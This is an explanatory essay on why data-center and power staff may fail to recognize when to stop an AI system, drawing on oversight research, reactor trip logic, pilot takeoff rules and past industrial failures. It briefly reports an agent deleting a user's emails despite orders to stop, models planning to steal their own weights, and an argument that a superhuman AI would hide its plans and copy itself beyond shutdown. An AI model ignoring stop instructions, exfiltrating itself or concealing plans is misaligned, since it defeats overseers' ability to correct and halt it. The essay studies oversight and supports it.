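# Why staff who control physical infrastructure may not recognize when an AI system should be stopped

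## What does a person need in order to stop an AI system?

Large AI systems run in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. People run these buildings, and other people run the power plants and grids that supply them. Some writers and politicians therefore regard physical control of the hardware as a safeguard, since somebody could switch off the machines if an AI system started to do serious harm. A technician at a data center can cut the power to a row of machines by opening a breaker. But she may see no reason to do so when an AI system is doing harm, because she monitors power draw, temperature and failed parts, which could all look normal.

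A workload is a computing job that runs on a set of these machines. The two main kinds of AI workload are training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes agents that complete tasks that would take a person hours, days or even weeks. The machines also produce measurements of their own operation, such as power draw, temperature and network traffic, which engineers call telemetry.

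Several groups of people could interrupt a workload. Facility staff run the building, power, cooling and hardware. They can cut power to a rack or a hall, or pull out a server, but they have no access to the software. Power staff operate the plants and the grid. Their switches act on a whole site or area, so they cannot stop one workload alone. Platform engineers work for the cloud company and manage the software layer on which customers' programs run. They can shut down one customer's machines without cutting power.

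The developer's responders are AI company staff who receive alerts about the company's systems and can halt them. At OpenAI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an automated monitor reads the reasoning text that agents write and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The technician who controls the physical infrastructure, by contrast, receives alarms about overheating and failed power supplies.

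### The argument in five steps

The case against relying on facility and power staff runs like this:

1. To stop a dangerous AI system on her own judgment, a person has to recognize that she should stop it.
2. To recognize this, she needs visible signs, and she has to be able to tie them to a process that people understand.
3. Nuclear reactors and aircraft give their operators such signs.
4. The physical layer of computing (power, heat, hardware faults) gives facility and power staff no such signs about an AI system.
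5. So the presence of these staff, by itself, gives people little leverage over an AI system.

This argument is pieced together from several writers, each of whom makes part of it. The link between stopping a system and recognizing the need to stop it comes from research on human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from several disciplines, holds that a person can intervene only if she understands enough "to recognize when action is needed" and has enough control to act. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the relevant cues have to reach the overseer and she has to notice them and read them correctly.

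The demand for a known process comes from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes how Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942 with hardly any of the precautions a modern regulator would want. Fermi ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down. He had set the multiplication factor (the average number of further fissions each fission sets off) at 100.06 percent, and he knew that another 0.65 percent would make the reaction explosive. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that his understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and "Certified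 Operators" would have added little if nobody had known what was happening inside the reactor. They concede that he could have been wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test were when it gave three times the expected yield.

Unlike Fermi, however, a reactor operator on a night shift did not design the reactor. Extending the example from Fermi to an operator, and then to a pilot, is a reconstruction of Soares and Yudkowsky's argument, as is the claim about power, heat and hardware faults. They write that people are very far from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions, and they mean everyone, including developers. They do not discuss what a technician could learn from her instruments.

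*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes a similar point with examples from engineering. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could, for instance, found and run a company.) The writer's former colleagues built sensors for a solar probe and guidance systems for missiles, and they knew exactly what each part should do, such as report one quantity every so many milliseconds within stated limits of noise and drift. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that runs a company, because its value lies in doing things nobody has thought of. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whom the essay answers, thinks that safety researchers are badly wrong to reject the practices of other engineering fields and that they should write the specification, at a length of hundreds of pages. A commenter suggests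 a middle course based on Nancy Leveson's work on industrial accidents, which is to specify only the unwanted outcomes and the states in which they become possible. The essay's reply to a similar objection is that nobody knows how to guarantee even "don't break the law".

Stopping an AI system requires less understanding than designing one. A person needs to know which states are intolerable and have some way to see them, but she doesn't need a theory of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore her repeated instructions to stop, until she did the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. She could see the deletions, and she knew she had told the agent not to act without her approval. So a person probably doesn't need to understand the process well, and it can be enough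 to see its effects and know what the system is supposed to be doing. A data center technician lacks both kinds of information, because a rack at full load looks healthy to her when customers rent machines to use them, and nobody has told her what this customer's agents may and may not do.

The words "on her own judgment" and "by itself" are also important to the argument because they allow for someone else recognizing the danger and telephoning her.

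### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) drew on computer science, psychology, law and philosophy to work out when a person who supervises an AI system reduces risk. They concluded that the person must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, all four together.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the relevant part of the world. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking an action that her workplace will ignore. Sterz and colleagues distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, like halting a production line for fun. The technician's breaker is a real, if unattractive, option for stopping the machines on her circuit. It may be only a pseudo-option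 for stopping the AI system, because powerful systems run across many computers and, as Axios put it, there is "no single plug to pull". A complete stop could take several steps, from halting one agent to cutting the power to a site.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide what to do. According to Sterz and colleagues, this usually includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, what risks and benefits are possible, how one can influence the system, what each option would do, and which result is best. This knowledge does not have to be perfect. The technician knows how she can intervene and what the breaker does to the hardware. She does not know what is running there, whether it is dangerous, or what else would shut down with it, since other customers' workloads may share the circuit.

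They define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can take this ability away, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders; their example is overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They also count reflexes as control, so a worker who slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague has made a real decision. A rested technician has self-control in this sense, but she might lose it if her job were to wait years for an event that never came.

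Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, and an overseer's role calls for wanting to reduce risk while giving other people's interests their due. The technician bears no ill will, but a good technician intends to keep machines running, and that can conflict with an overseer's aim of reducing risk. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. They also observe that people who must file a report after overriding a system, and who expect to have no good explanation, may decide to leave it alone. This applies well to the breaker, because somebody has to explain an unplanned outage at a data center.

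They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer. Adding an intervention option, such as a stop button, helps only with causal power. Training is the only factor that helps with all four conditions. A plan that consists of having people within reach of breakers therefore meets only one of the four conditions, and only partly.

In this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. A technician who cannot tell what her machines are doing is therefore not to blame for leaving them on. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organization creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An organization would come close to this if it named facility staff as a safeguard only because they control the breaker.

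How much knowledge counts as "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. A technician who knew very little about AI might still know enough if she knew only that the developer had lost control of an agent running in her hall and wanted the hall shut down.

A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, built on the four conditions in the summer of 2025. In its report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, one working group describes human oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation, which depends heavily on the other safeguards and may be spread across several people and roles. Sterz and colleagues wrote their definition for individuals but noted that others could adapt it to groups. Sharing oversight matters a great deal for the technician, who could operate the breaker while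 someone else supplies the knowledge, so that nobody has to meet every condition alone.

Another of the seminar's groups worked through a case similar to the technician's. A remote overseer is in charge of many self-driving vehicles that she does not watch continuously, and the vehicles escalate critical situations to her. The group wanted her to receive the type of vehicle, its location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action before she takes over. They also asked whether the vehicle has a safe state (a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm) and whether anyone can enforce it unconditionally. A third group, on software that matches applicants to jobs, found it hard to define a safe state for a system that does not act in real time, and asked for clarity about the authority of each oversight role. A technician who has a breaker but no instructions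 has not been told why the system should be stopped, and has no assurance that cutting power to the hall would leave the system in a safe state.

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of the same seminar, add that oversight "does not arise incidentally". An organization has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. Unless this has been done for facility staff, they do not oversee AI systems in this sense, even if they work next to the machines. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as mainly specifying an agent's task beforehand and inspecting its work, rather than monitoring it live. If that is right, people who only watch a system run are poorly placed to oversee it, even when they can read the software's logs.

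### Does dependence on hardware give people leverage?

Those who think so point out that AI needs machines and electricity, and that people supply both. In 2024 a group of academic and industry researchers called computing power an especially good point of intervention because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from very few suppliers, as HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reported. "Excludable" means that someone can keep others from using it. A program may get around a rule written in software, but the loss of its hardware would be much harder to get around.

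The idea also appears in the popular press. *The only way to slow AI is to stop building power plants* (Debes, 2026), a letter to the Los Angeles Times, argues that AI has already defeated existing security and will defeat any kill switch, so people must deny it electricity and computing power instead. President Trump expressed more confidence in switches; Axios quotes him as saying that "we always have something to stop them".

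In October 2026, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley, with more than two dozen co-authors, proposed that manufacturers stop making chips capable of training frontier models, for perhaps ten years, and make inference-only chips instead. Existing models would still answer questions, but new ones would become impractical to train. Fithian and Holliday explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They think it could work because training takes infrastructure on a huge scale and a few companies dominate the supply of chips.

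The great merit of a plan like this is that governments decide in advance, so nobody has to recognize in the moment that an AI system should be stopped. But the leverage then belongs to governments and chip makers, who use it years before any emergency, and staff on shift get none of it. The same is true of Debes's proposal to stop construction.

Steve Newman doubts that people would use the leverage even if they saw warning signs. He wrote *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, on his blog Second Thoughts, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back under pressure. People who can shut down an AI system usually have reasons not to. A shutdown would hurt particular people, such as shareholders and customers, while the benefit would be a lower chance of some unknown disaster, spread over everyone. There would also be no proof that a correct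 decision was correct. If NASA had postponed the Challenger launch in 1986, no explosion would have shown that launching in the cold was dangerous. So people wait for a little more evidence and then decide in a hurry. They also may not know how to carry out the decision. In Newman's example, an engineer who wanted to switch off GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have had to find dozens of separate systems, some of which Microsoft ran. Microsoft did withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after release, but accidentally switched it back on a week later.

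Most of what a person needs in order to stop an AI system concerns intentions and causal power, and Newman's remedies address these needs. He would give an independent body the authority to stop the system, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a failed rocket. He also wants stop criteria that are fixed in advance and oblige someone to halt the system, though he expects them to be hard to write. Engineers would build a fast global shutdown, and staff would rehearse it. Even with these measures, he considers "we can always shut it down" an "extremely questionable safety plan".

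One of Newman's readers drew the opposite lesson from the same episode. The reader commented that the board did remove Altman, and that it had support while people presumed he had done something bad but lost it when no actual reason appeared. Switching off an AI would also work, the reader argued, if there were a real reason. This is a good reply to Newman's pessimism about people's will to act. But it still depends on recognition, because a real reason has to come from someone who can see what the system is doing.

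Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that such a person would recognize the need to stop an AI system in time. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on their book's website, they argue that companies do not like to turn off data centers that earn them money. When companies observed models planning to steal their own weights (the files of parameters that make up a model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the test was contrived or the model was too incompetent to succeed. A smarter-than-human AI would also have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it had copied itself to computers that nobody would switch off.

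The claim about revenue and excuses describes how companies had behaved when Soares and Yudkowsky wrote, and the agent incidents of 2026 provide newer evidence on it. The claim about concealment is a deduction about a system more capable than any they had observed, and a record of successful shutdowns would not refute it. If the deduction is correct, better instruments for facility staff would help only against weaker systems, because the system Soares and Yudkowsky most fear would give no one, including its developer, a sign in time.

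## How do reactor operators and pilots know when to stop?

Reactor operators and pilots can see when something is going wrong largely because engineers worked out long beforehand which readings come before damage and turned those readings into stop criteria. During a shift or flight, a person or machine mostly compares a measurement with a preset limit.

### How a reactor trips

In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, uranium atoms split, heating the fuel and releasing neutrons that split more atoms. Pumps push high-pressure water past the fuel, and the water carries the heat to steam generators, which supply steam to the turbine. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. Dropping all the rods into the core, which engineers call a reactor trip, stops the chain reaction within seconds.

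The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text on one manufacturer's reactors, explains the automatic trip with the example of rising pressure:

1. Four separate channels measure the pressure in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. It is normally 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi).
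2. In each channel, an electronic switch compares the reading with a setpoint of 2,385 psi.
3. When two of the four channels exceed the setpoint, a logic circuit cuts the current to the coils that hold the trip breakers closed.
4. The breakers open and cut the power to the mechanisms that hold up the rods.
5. The rods fall into the core. The NRC's model technical specifications, the operating limits that become part of a plant's license, typically give them 2.2 seconds.

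Two of the four channels must agree before the protection system stops the reactor, so one faulty sensor cannot stop it alone, and the other three channels can still stop it when necessary. Each channel has its own wiring and power supply. The system needs electricity to keep the reactor running but not to stop it, so a loss of power, which the NRC considers the system's most likely failure, puts it in a safe or acceptable state.

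The manual describes sixteen kinds of trip signal. These are some of the automatic ones:

| Measured quantity | The reactor trips when | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons leaking from the core, which indicate its power | power exceeds 109 percent of its rated value | Overheated fuel |
| Pressure of the cooling water | it exceeds 2,385 psi | A burst cooling system |
| Water level in the pressurizer | it exceeds 92 percent | The tank fills up and the pressure climbs |
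| Water level in a steam generator | it drops below 11.5 percent | The core's heat has nowhere to go |
| Flow of cooling water | it is low in any one loop while power is above about 39 percent | Steam covers the fuel rods and insulates them |

Operators can block some of the startup trips once the reactor has passed a certain power level, and the system restores them when power falls again. Nobody can block the 109 percent trip or the high-pressure trip.

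The setpoints come from physical limits. Designers built the cooling system for 2,500 psi, measured from a vacuum. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, the system's safety valves keep the pressure from rising more than ten percent above that figure, to 2,750 psi. That equals 2,735 psi measured from atmospheric pressure, as the other figures here are, and is also the safety limit in the model specifications. The trip comes 150 psi above normal pressure and 350 psi below the limit. Federal law requires this kind of margin. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a setting must be chosen so that automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit.

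Some limits depend on several quantities at once. If the fuel gets too hot for the water around it, a film of steam forms on the rods, much less heat escapes, and the metal around the fuel overheats. No single thermometer can show how close the core is to this point. The protection system therefore measures how much the water heats up as it passes through the core, and keeps recalculating the highest rise it will allow. Leaving out a term that corrects for how fast the temperature is changing, the formula is:

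setpoint = ΔT₀ × [K₁ − K₂(T − T′) + K₃(P − P′) − f(ΔI)]

Here ΔT₀ is the temperature rise at full power. T and P are the water's average temperature and its pressure, and T′ and P′ are their normal values at full power. ΔI is the difference in power between the top and bottom of the core, and engineers set the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ beforehand. The allowed rise shrinks if the water is hotter than normal, if its pressure is lower, or if the power is unevenly distributed, because each of these makes the steam film more likely to form. When the actual rise comes within 3 percent of the setpoint, the system stops anyone from withdrawing rods and reduces the load on the turbine. If the rise still reaches the setpoint, the reactor trips.

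Nobody could do this calculation by eye during a shift. *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT* (Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues, 1977) is an entire report on this trip and one related trip. Eight people at Westinghouse wrote it, and the approved version is dated 1986.

The control room also has two manual trip switches, which work independently of the automatic circuits. The NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.3.5, Reactor Trip System (RTS) Manual Actuation* (2014), which covers a newer Westinghouse design called the AP1000, notes that an operator can use the switch whenever a reading is moving rapidly toward its setpoint, so she can act before the automatic system does. But the safety analyses do not rely on the manual trip, so the case that the plant is safe does not depend on the operator noticing a problem.

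A reactor operator relies on a number from people who have worked out the margin to a steam film, rather than doing the calculation. The data center technician's lack of a theory of what an AI model is doing therefore matters less to the comparison than it first appears, but nobody has given the technician a reading that indicates danger from an AI system the way 2,385 psi indicates danger from a reactor.

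### Responding without a diagnosis

A reactor trip ends the chain reaction, but the crew may still have to deal with a broken plant. Under older emergency procedures, operators first had to decide which accident they were facing, such as a broken pipe or a leaking steam generator tube. They then followed the instructions for that accident, which were the wrong ones if they had misdiagnosed it.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US plants adopted symptom-based procedures, which tell operators to respond to readings before they know the cause. In a Westinghouse plant, the crew first confirms that the rods have dropped, that the turbine has stopped and that the emergency equipment has electricity. It also monitors six safety functions in order of priority:

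- The chain reaction has stopped.
- Water is cooling the core.
- The heat has somewhere to go.
- The reactor vessel is not at risk of cracking.
- The containment building is holding.
- There is enough water in the cooling system.

Reactor operators check each safety function with a short decision tree that ends in a color. If the color is red, they go straight to a procedure for restoring that function. Core cooling, for example, is red when thermometers at the top of the core show more than 1,200°F, whatever the cause. The operators still try to identify the fault, and they have procedures for particular faults, but they don't wait for a diagnosis before cooling the core.

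Operators also need to pick out the important readings. The protection system alone drives about 200 status lamps and 100 alarm panels in the control room. Regulators therefore called for a safety parameter display, a console that brings together the few measurements needed to tell whether the plant is safe. It shows trends and when a reading approaches or passes a limit. The display has to cover the chain reaction, core cooling, the integrity of the cooling system, radioactivity and the containment building.

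Symptom-based procedures weaken the second step of the argument, which requires a person to tie the signs to a process that people understand, because an operator can act correctly on a sign without identifying its cause. However, the method works only because engineers could list the functions that matter and find a measurement for each one. The list is short because the protection system has one overall purpose, to prevent a release of radioactivity. Such a list would be much harder to write for an AI agent, which can do harm in about as many ways as people can use it.

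### Who may shut a reactor down?

The NRC says the manual trip ensures that the operator "can initiate a reactor trip at any time", but the authority to use it comes from elsewhere. ANSI N18.7, a 1976 industry standard that the NRC endorsed, gives reactor operators both the authority and the responsibility to shut the reactor down when they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. They must also shut it down if a reading passes its setpoint and the automatic trip does not happen. Under the same standard, they are to believe their instruments until someone shows that the instruments are wrong.

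In many situations, the plant's license specifies when the crew must shut the reactor down. Under the model specifications, if the plant exceeds the pressure limit while running, the crew has one hour to correct it and shut the reactor down. If the plant fails to meet an operating condition and the specifications offer no other remedy, the crew must begin preparing to shut down within an hour and have the chain reaction stopped within seven. Similar time limits apply when the switches for manually stopping the reactor fail. On the AP1000, the crew has 48 hours to repair one failed manual trip channel. If it can't, or if both channels have failed, it must shut the reactor down within another six hours.

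An operator can trip the reactor on her own judgment, but she needs approval to break a license condition. In an emergency, staff may do so if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would be enough. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that the approval must come from a licensed senior operator or someone more senior. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes these provisions conditions of every operating license for a power reactor.

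### What tells a pilot to stop?

A pilot faces a similar problem during takeoff, but she has only seconds. If an engine fails early on the runway, she should brake, but if it fails late, braking would take the aircraft off the end of the runway, so it is safer to take off on the remaining engine. V1 is the highest speed at which she can begin to stop and still have enough runway. It must also be high enough for the aircraft to continue after an engine failure and clear a required height. If no speed meets both conditions, the aircraft is too heavy for that runway.

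A simplified example shows why crews calculate V1 before they start to roll. Suppose a jet on a 2,500-meter runway gains 2 meters per second of speed every second, and loses 3 under full braking. US certification rules add a margin of two seconds at V1. If the pilot decides to stop at speed v, the total distance in meters is:

v²/(2 × 2) + 2v + v²/(2 × 3)

On a 2,500-meter runway, the jet in this example can reach about 75 meters per second, or 146 knots, and still stop before the end. It uses 1,410 meters to reach that speed, 150 in the next two seconds at that speed and 940 to stop. If the pilot hesitates for 2.6 seconds, the jet reaches 156 knots and needs about 2,840 meters, so it leaves the end of the runway at about 88 knots. Real calculations also account for weight, wind, temperature, slope and whether the runway is wet.

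During takeoff, one pilot watches the airspeed and calls out V1, the speed after which the crew no longer stops for an engine failure. If an engine fails at 120 knots, before V1, the captain closes the thrust levers, brakes, raises the wing panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels, and uses reverse thrust. She doesn't ask whether a bird or a broken blade caused the failure. If the same failure happens at 150 knots, after V1, she continues the takeoff, climbs on the other engine and comes back to land. Many airlines have captains take their hand off the thrust levers at V1 so that nobody stops out of habit.

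Captains still have to use judgment, because the calculation settles only whether there is room to stop. Airlines typically tell them to stop for almost any fault below 80 or 100 knots, but above that speed only for a serious one, such as a fire or an engine failure, or if they believe the aircraft will not fly. A captain may have a second or two to judge whether it will.

An aircraft's stall warning works in much the same way. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle and the airflow separates from it. On an airliner, small vanes on the nose measure the angle, and a motor shakes the control column when the angle becomes dangerous. US certification rules require the warning to begin at least 5 knots or 5 percent above the stalling speed, whichever is greater. A light alone is not enough, because the pilot might be looking elsewhere. When the warning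 begins, the pilot lowers the nose before working out why the aircraft got so slow.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, published criteria for a stabilized approach to landing. By 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft should be on the correct path with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Its speed should be between its reference landing speed and 20 knots above that, and it should be descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute. If it fails any of these tests below that height, the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Crews often continue anyway, even though they have been told the limits.

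A captain also has clear legal authority to act on these signs. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of the aviation rules, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may deviate from the rules. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes this as permission given "in advance". At airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the captain full control, "without limitation", over the other crew members.

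Air traffic control does not take over the pilot's responsibility for deciding when to stop. Morris points out in *IFR Pilot Privileges and Limitations* that a pilot cleared to land by the tower must still watch for anything that would make the landing unsafe. If she sees something, she breaks off the landing and tells the controller as soon as she can.

### What the two professions share

Reactor operators and pilots have six things in common that help them to stop in time:

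| Feature | Reactor operator | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Physics of fission and heat transfer | Aerodynamics and the mechanics of braking |
| Independent sensors | Separate channels for each trip; neutron detectors outside the core and thermometers inside it | Separate airspeed instruments for each pilot, and a standby |
| Thresholds | Trip setpoints and color-coded safety functions | V1, stall warning and approach criteria |
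| Rehearsed responses | Emergency procedures practiced in a simulator | Rejected takeoffs, stall recoveries and go-arounds practiced in a simulator |
| Authority | Manual trip without asking permission | Final authority over the flight |
| Known safe state | Rods in the core and water cooling it | Stopped on the runway, or flying with speed and height to spare |

Reactor operators and pilots can rely on the designers' causal model, as long as the designers have turned it into thresholds for stopping. They still need instrument readings, practice, and the authority to stop.

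The safe state is less clear-cut than the other features, because a tripped reactor keeps producing heat as its fission products decay. This decay heat is roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power just after the trip and about 1.5 percent an hour later. In a plant that produces 2,893 megawatts of heat at full power, the size used in the model specifications, it starts at almost 190 megawatts. When those specifications require a full shutdown, they allow up to 37 hours to cool the water to about 200°F, and the core needs cooling even after that. The eCFR therefore counts equipment as basic to safety if the plant needs it to shut the reactor down "and maintain it in a safe shutdown condition". At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

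A pilot cannot stop an aircraft in the air, so she has to keep it flying until she lands. Above V1, her safest course is usually to continue the takeoff even if the aircraft is damaged. A go-around gives her more time, but only until the fuel runs low.

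## When do trained operators fail to act on the signs they have?

Reactor operators, grid operators, stock traders and pilots have let a dangerous process continue even though they had instruments and the power to intervene. Official investigations of four such events and a survey of airline pilots point to three kinds of failure. Some operators had a sign that misled them, some had no sign, and some had a correct sign but did not respond to it correctly.

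### A misleading sign: Three Mile Island

At about 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, lost the normal flow of water to its steam generators. The generators could no longer remove enough heat from the core, so the pressure of the cooling water rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to release steam, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for about two hours and twenty-two minutes.

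The operators at Three Mile Island thought the valve had closed because of a light on their panel. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had moved. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year before the accident.

Other readings contradicted the light. BTW Media reports hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water and falling pressure in the cooling system. But the operators had to pick these out from more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, and they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the number of alarms among the accident's root causes. Fourteen seconds in, one operator noticed that the emergency pumps for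 the steam generators were running, but he missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the water from those pumps. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The crew took eight minutes to find and open the valves.

The operators' most damaging action followed from an accurate reading. Other emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise, and they had learned in training never to let the tank fill. They concluded that the system had too much water and throttled the pumps. But the water around the core had begun to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The level rose while the core was losing water, and about half of it eventually melted.

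Anyone who knows the pressure and temperature of water can work out whether it is boiling. The operators had both readings, but no instrument combined them. The President's Commission also found that they had never had specific training in the dangers of boiling in the core, even though the plant's owner believed that boiling had occurred there in an incident the year before.

The automatic trip worked as its designers intended. The operators then failed to keep the stopped reactor in a safe state, a task for which they had no simple threshold. They had the authority to close a second valve behind the leaking one at any time, and once they understood that there was a leak, closing that valve ended it.

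### No sign: the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. The operators at FirstEnergy, the utility where it began, relied on software to sound an alarm when a line switched off or a reading passed a limit. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructed the afternoon:

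| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | The alarm software froze | They did not notice |
| 2:32 | AEP, a neighboring utility, called about a shared line that had switched off and on again | They had no alarm for it and dismissed the report |
| 2:54 | The backup computer failed too, and the system paged the IT staff | The IT staff did not tell them |
| 3:05 | A major line touched a tree and switched off | They did not know |
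| 3:32 | A second line touched a tree and switched off | They did not know |
| 3:36 | MISO, the regional coordinator, called about an overload | FirstEnergy says it then found the first line out, but investigators saw no record of this |
| 3:41 | A third line touched a tree and switched off | They had no alarm for it |
| 3:42 | An operator told the IT staff that the alarms were not working | They now knew about the alarms |
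| 4:06 | A fourth line switched off, and the failure spread beyond Ohio | They could no longer contain it |

The control system was still collecting accurate measurements, and the operators could have checked its screens by hand if they had known the alarms had failed. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Paper charts on the wall drew flat lines because the computer feeding them had locked up, but nobody seems to have noticed. The IT staff restarted the main computer at 3:08, and its diagnostics indicated that every expected process was running, although the alarm software was still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in.

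MISO should have provided a second check, but an analyst there had switched off automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid so that he could fix an error. He fixed it, forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, and went to lunch.

All three lines failed because the trees under them had grown too tall. Each was carrying less than its rated maximum, and the first was at only 44 percent. An alarm for excess load would therefore have given no warning, and the operators needed the simpler alarm that sounds when a line opens.

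FirstEnergy's dispatchers might have stopped the blackout by shedding load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. They had the authority to do this and, under the industry's operating policies, the responsibility. The investigators modeled what would have happened if the dispatchers had cut off 500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41. The voltage at a key substation would have risen from 91.7 to 95.6 percent of normal, and the load on the third line would have dropped from 91 to 87 percent of its emergency rating. Cutting another 500 megawatts would have lowered the load to 81 percent. The third line might have failed anyway, since a tree had already touched it. But in the model, this load shedding kept the fourth line in service, and the loss of that line let the failure spread.

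Silverstein, a member of the investigation, gave a larger figure in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, saying the blackout "would have been a local Ohio problem" if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 megawatts. The company was supplying about 12,080 megawatts at 3:00 p.m., so the estimates range from 4 to 12 percent of its load. The deadline for acting is clearer. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report of NERC, the industry's reliability council, nobody could easily have stopped the cascade once the fourth line failed at 4:05:57. That left the operators an hour from the loss of the first line.

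For the last 24 minutes of that hour, they knew that their alarms had failed. They discussed a full restart of the control system with the IT staff but decided against it because they considered the grid's condition precarious. They still did not shed load. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explains that operators at FirstEnergy and the neighboring organizations "either did not know or understand enough about system conditions". Shedding load is also a rare and drastic step that is certain to black out thousands of customers, while the event it is meant to prevent may not happen.

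### Harm without a visible cause: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces how this happened:

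1. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers.
2. In late July, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
3. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
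4. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the rest.
5. On August 1, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. With nothing to count the shares, it kept sending orders.

The server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

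Knight's staff had signs before and during the event. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, sounded no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

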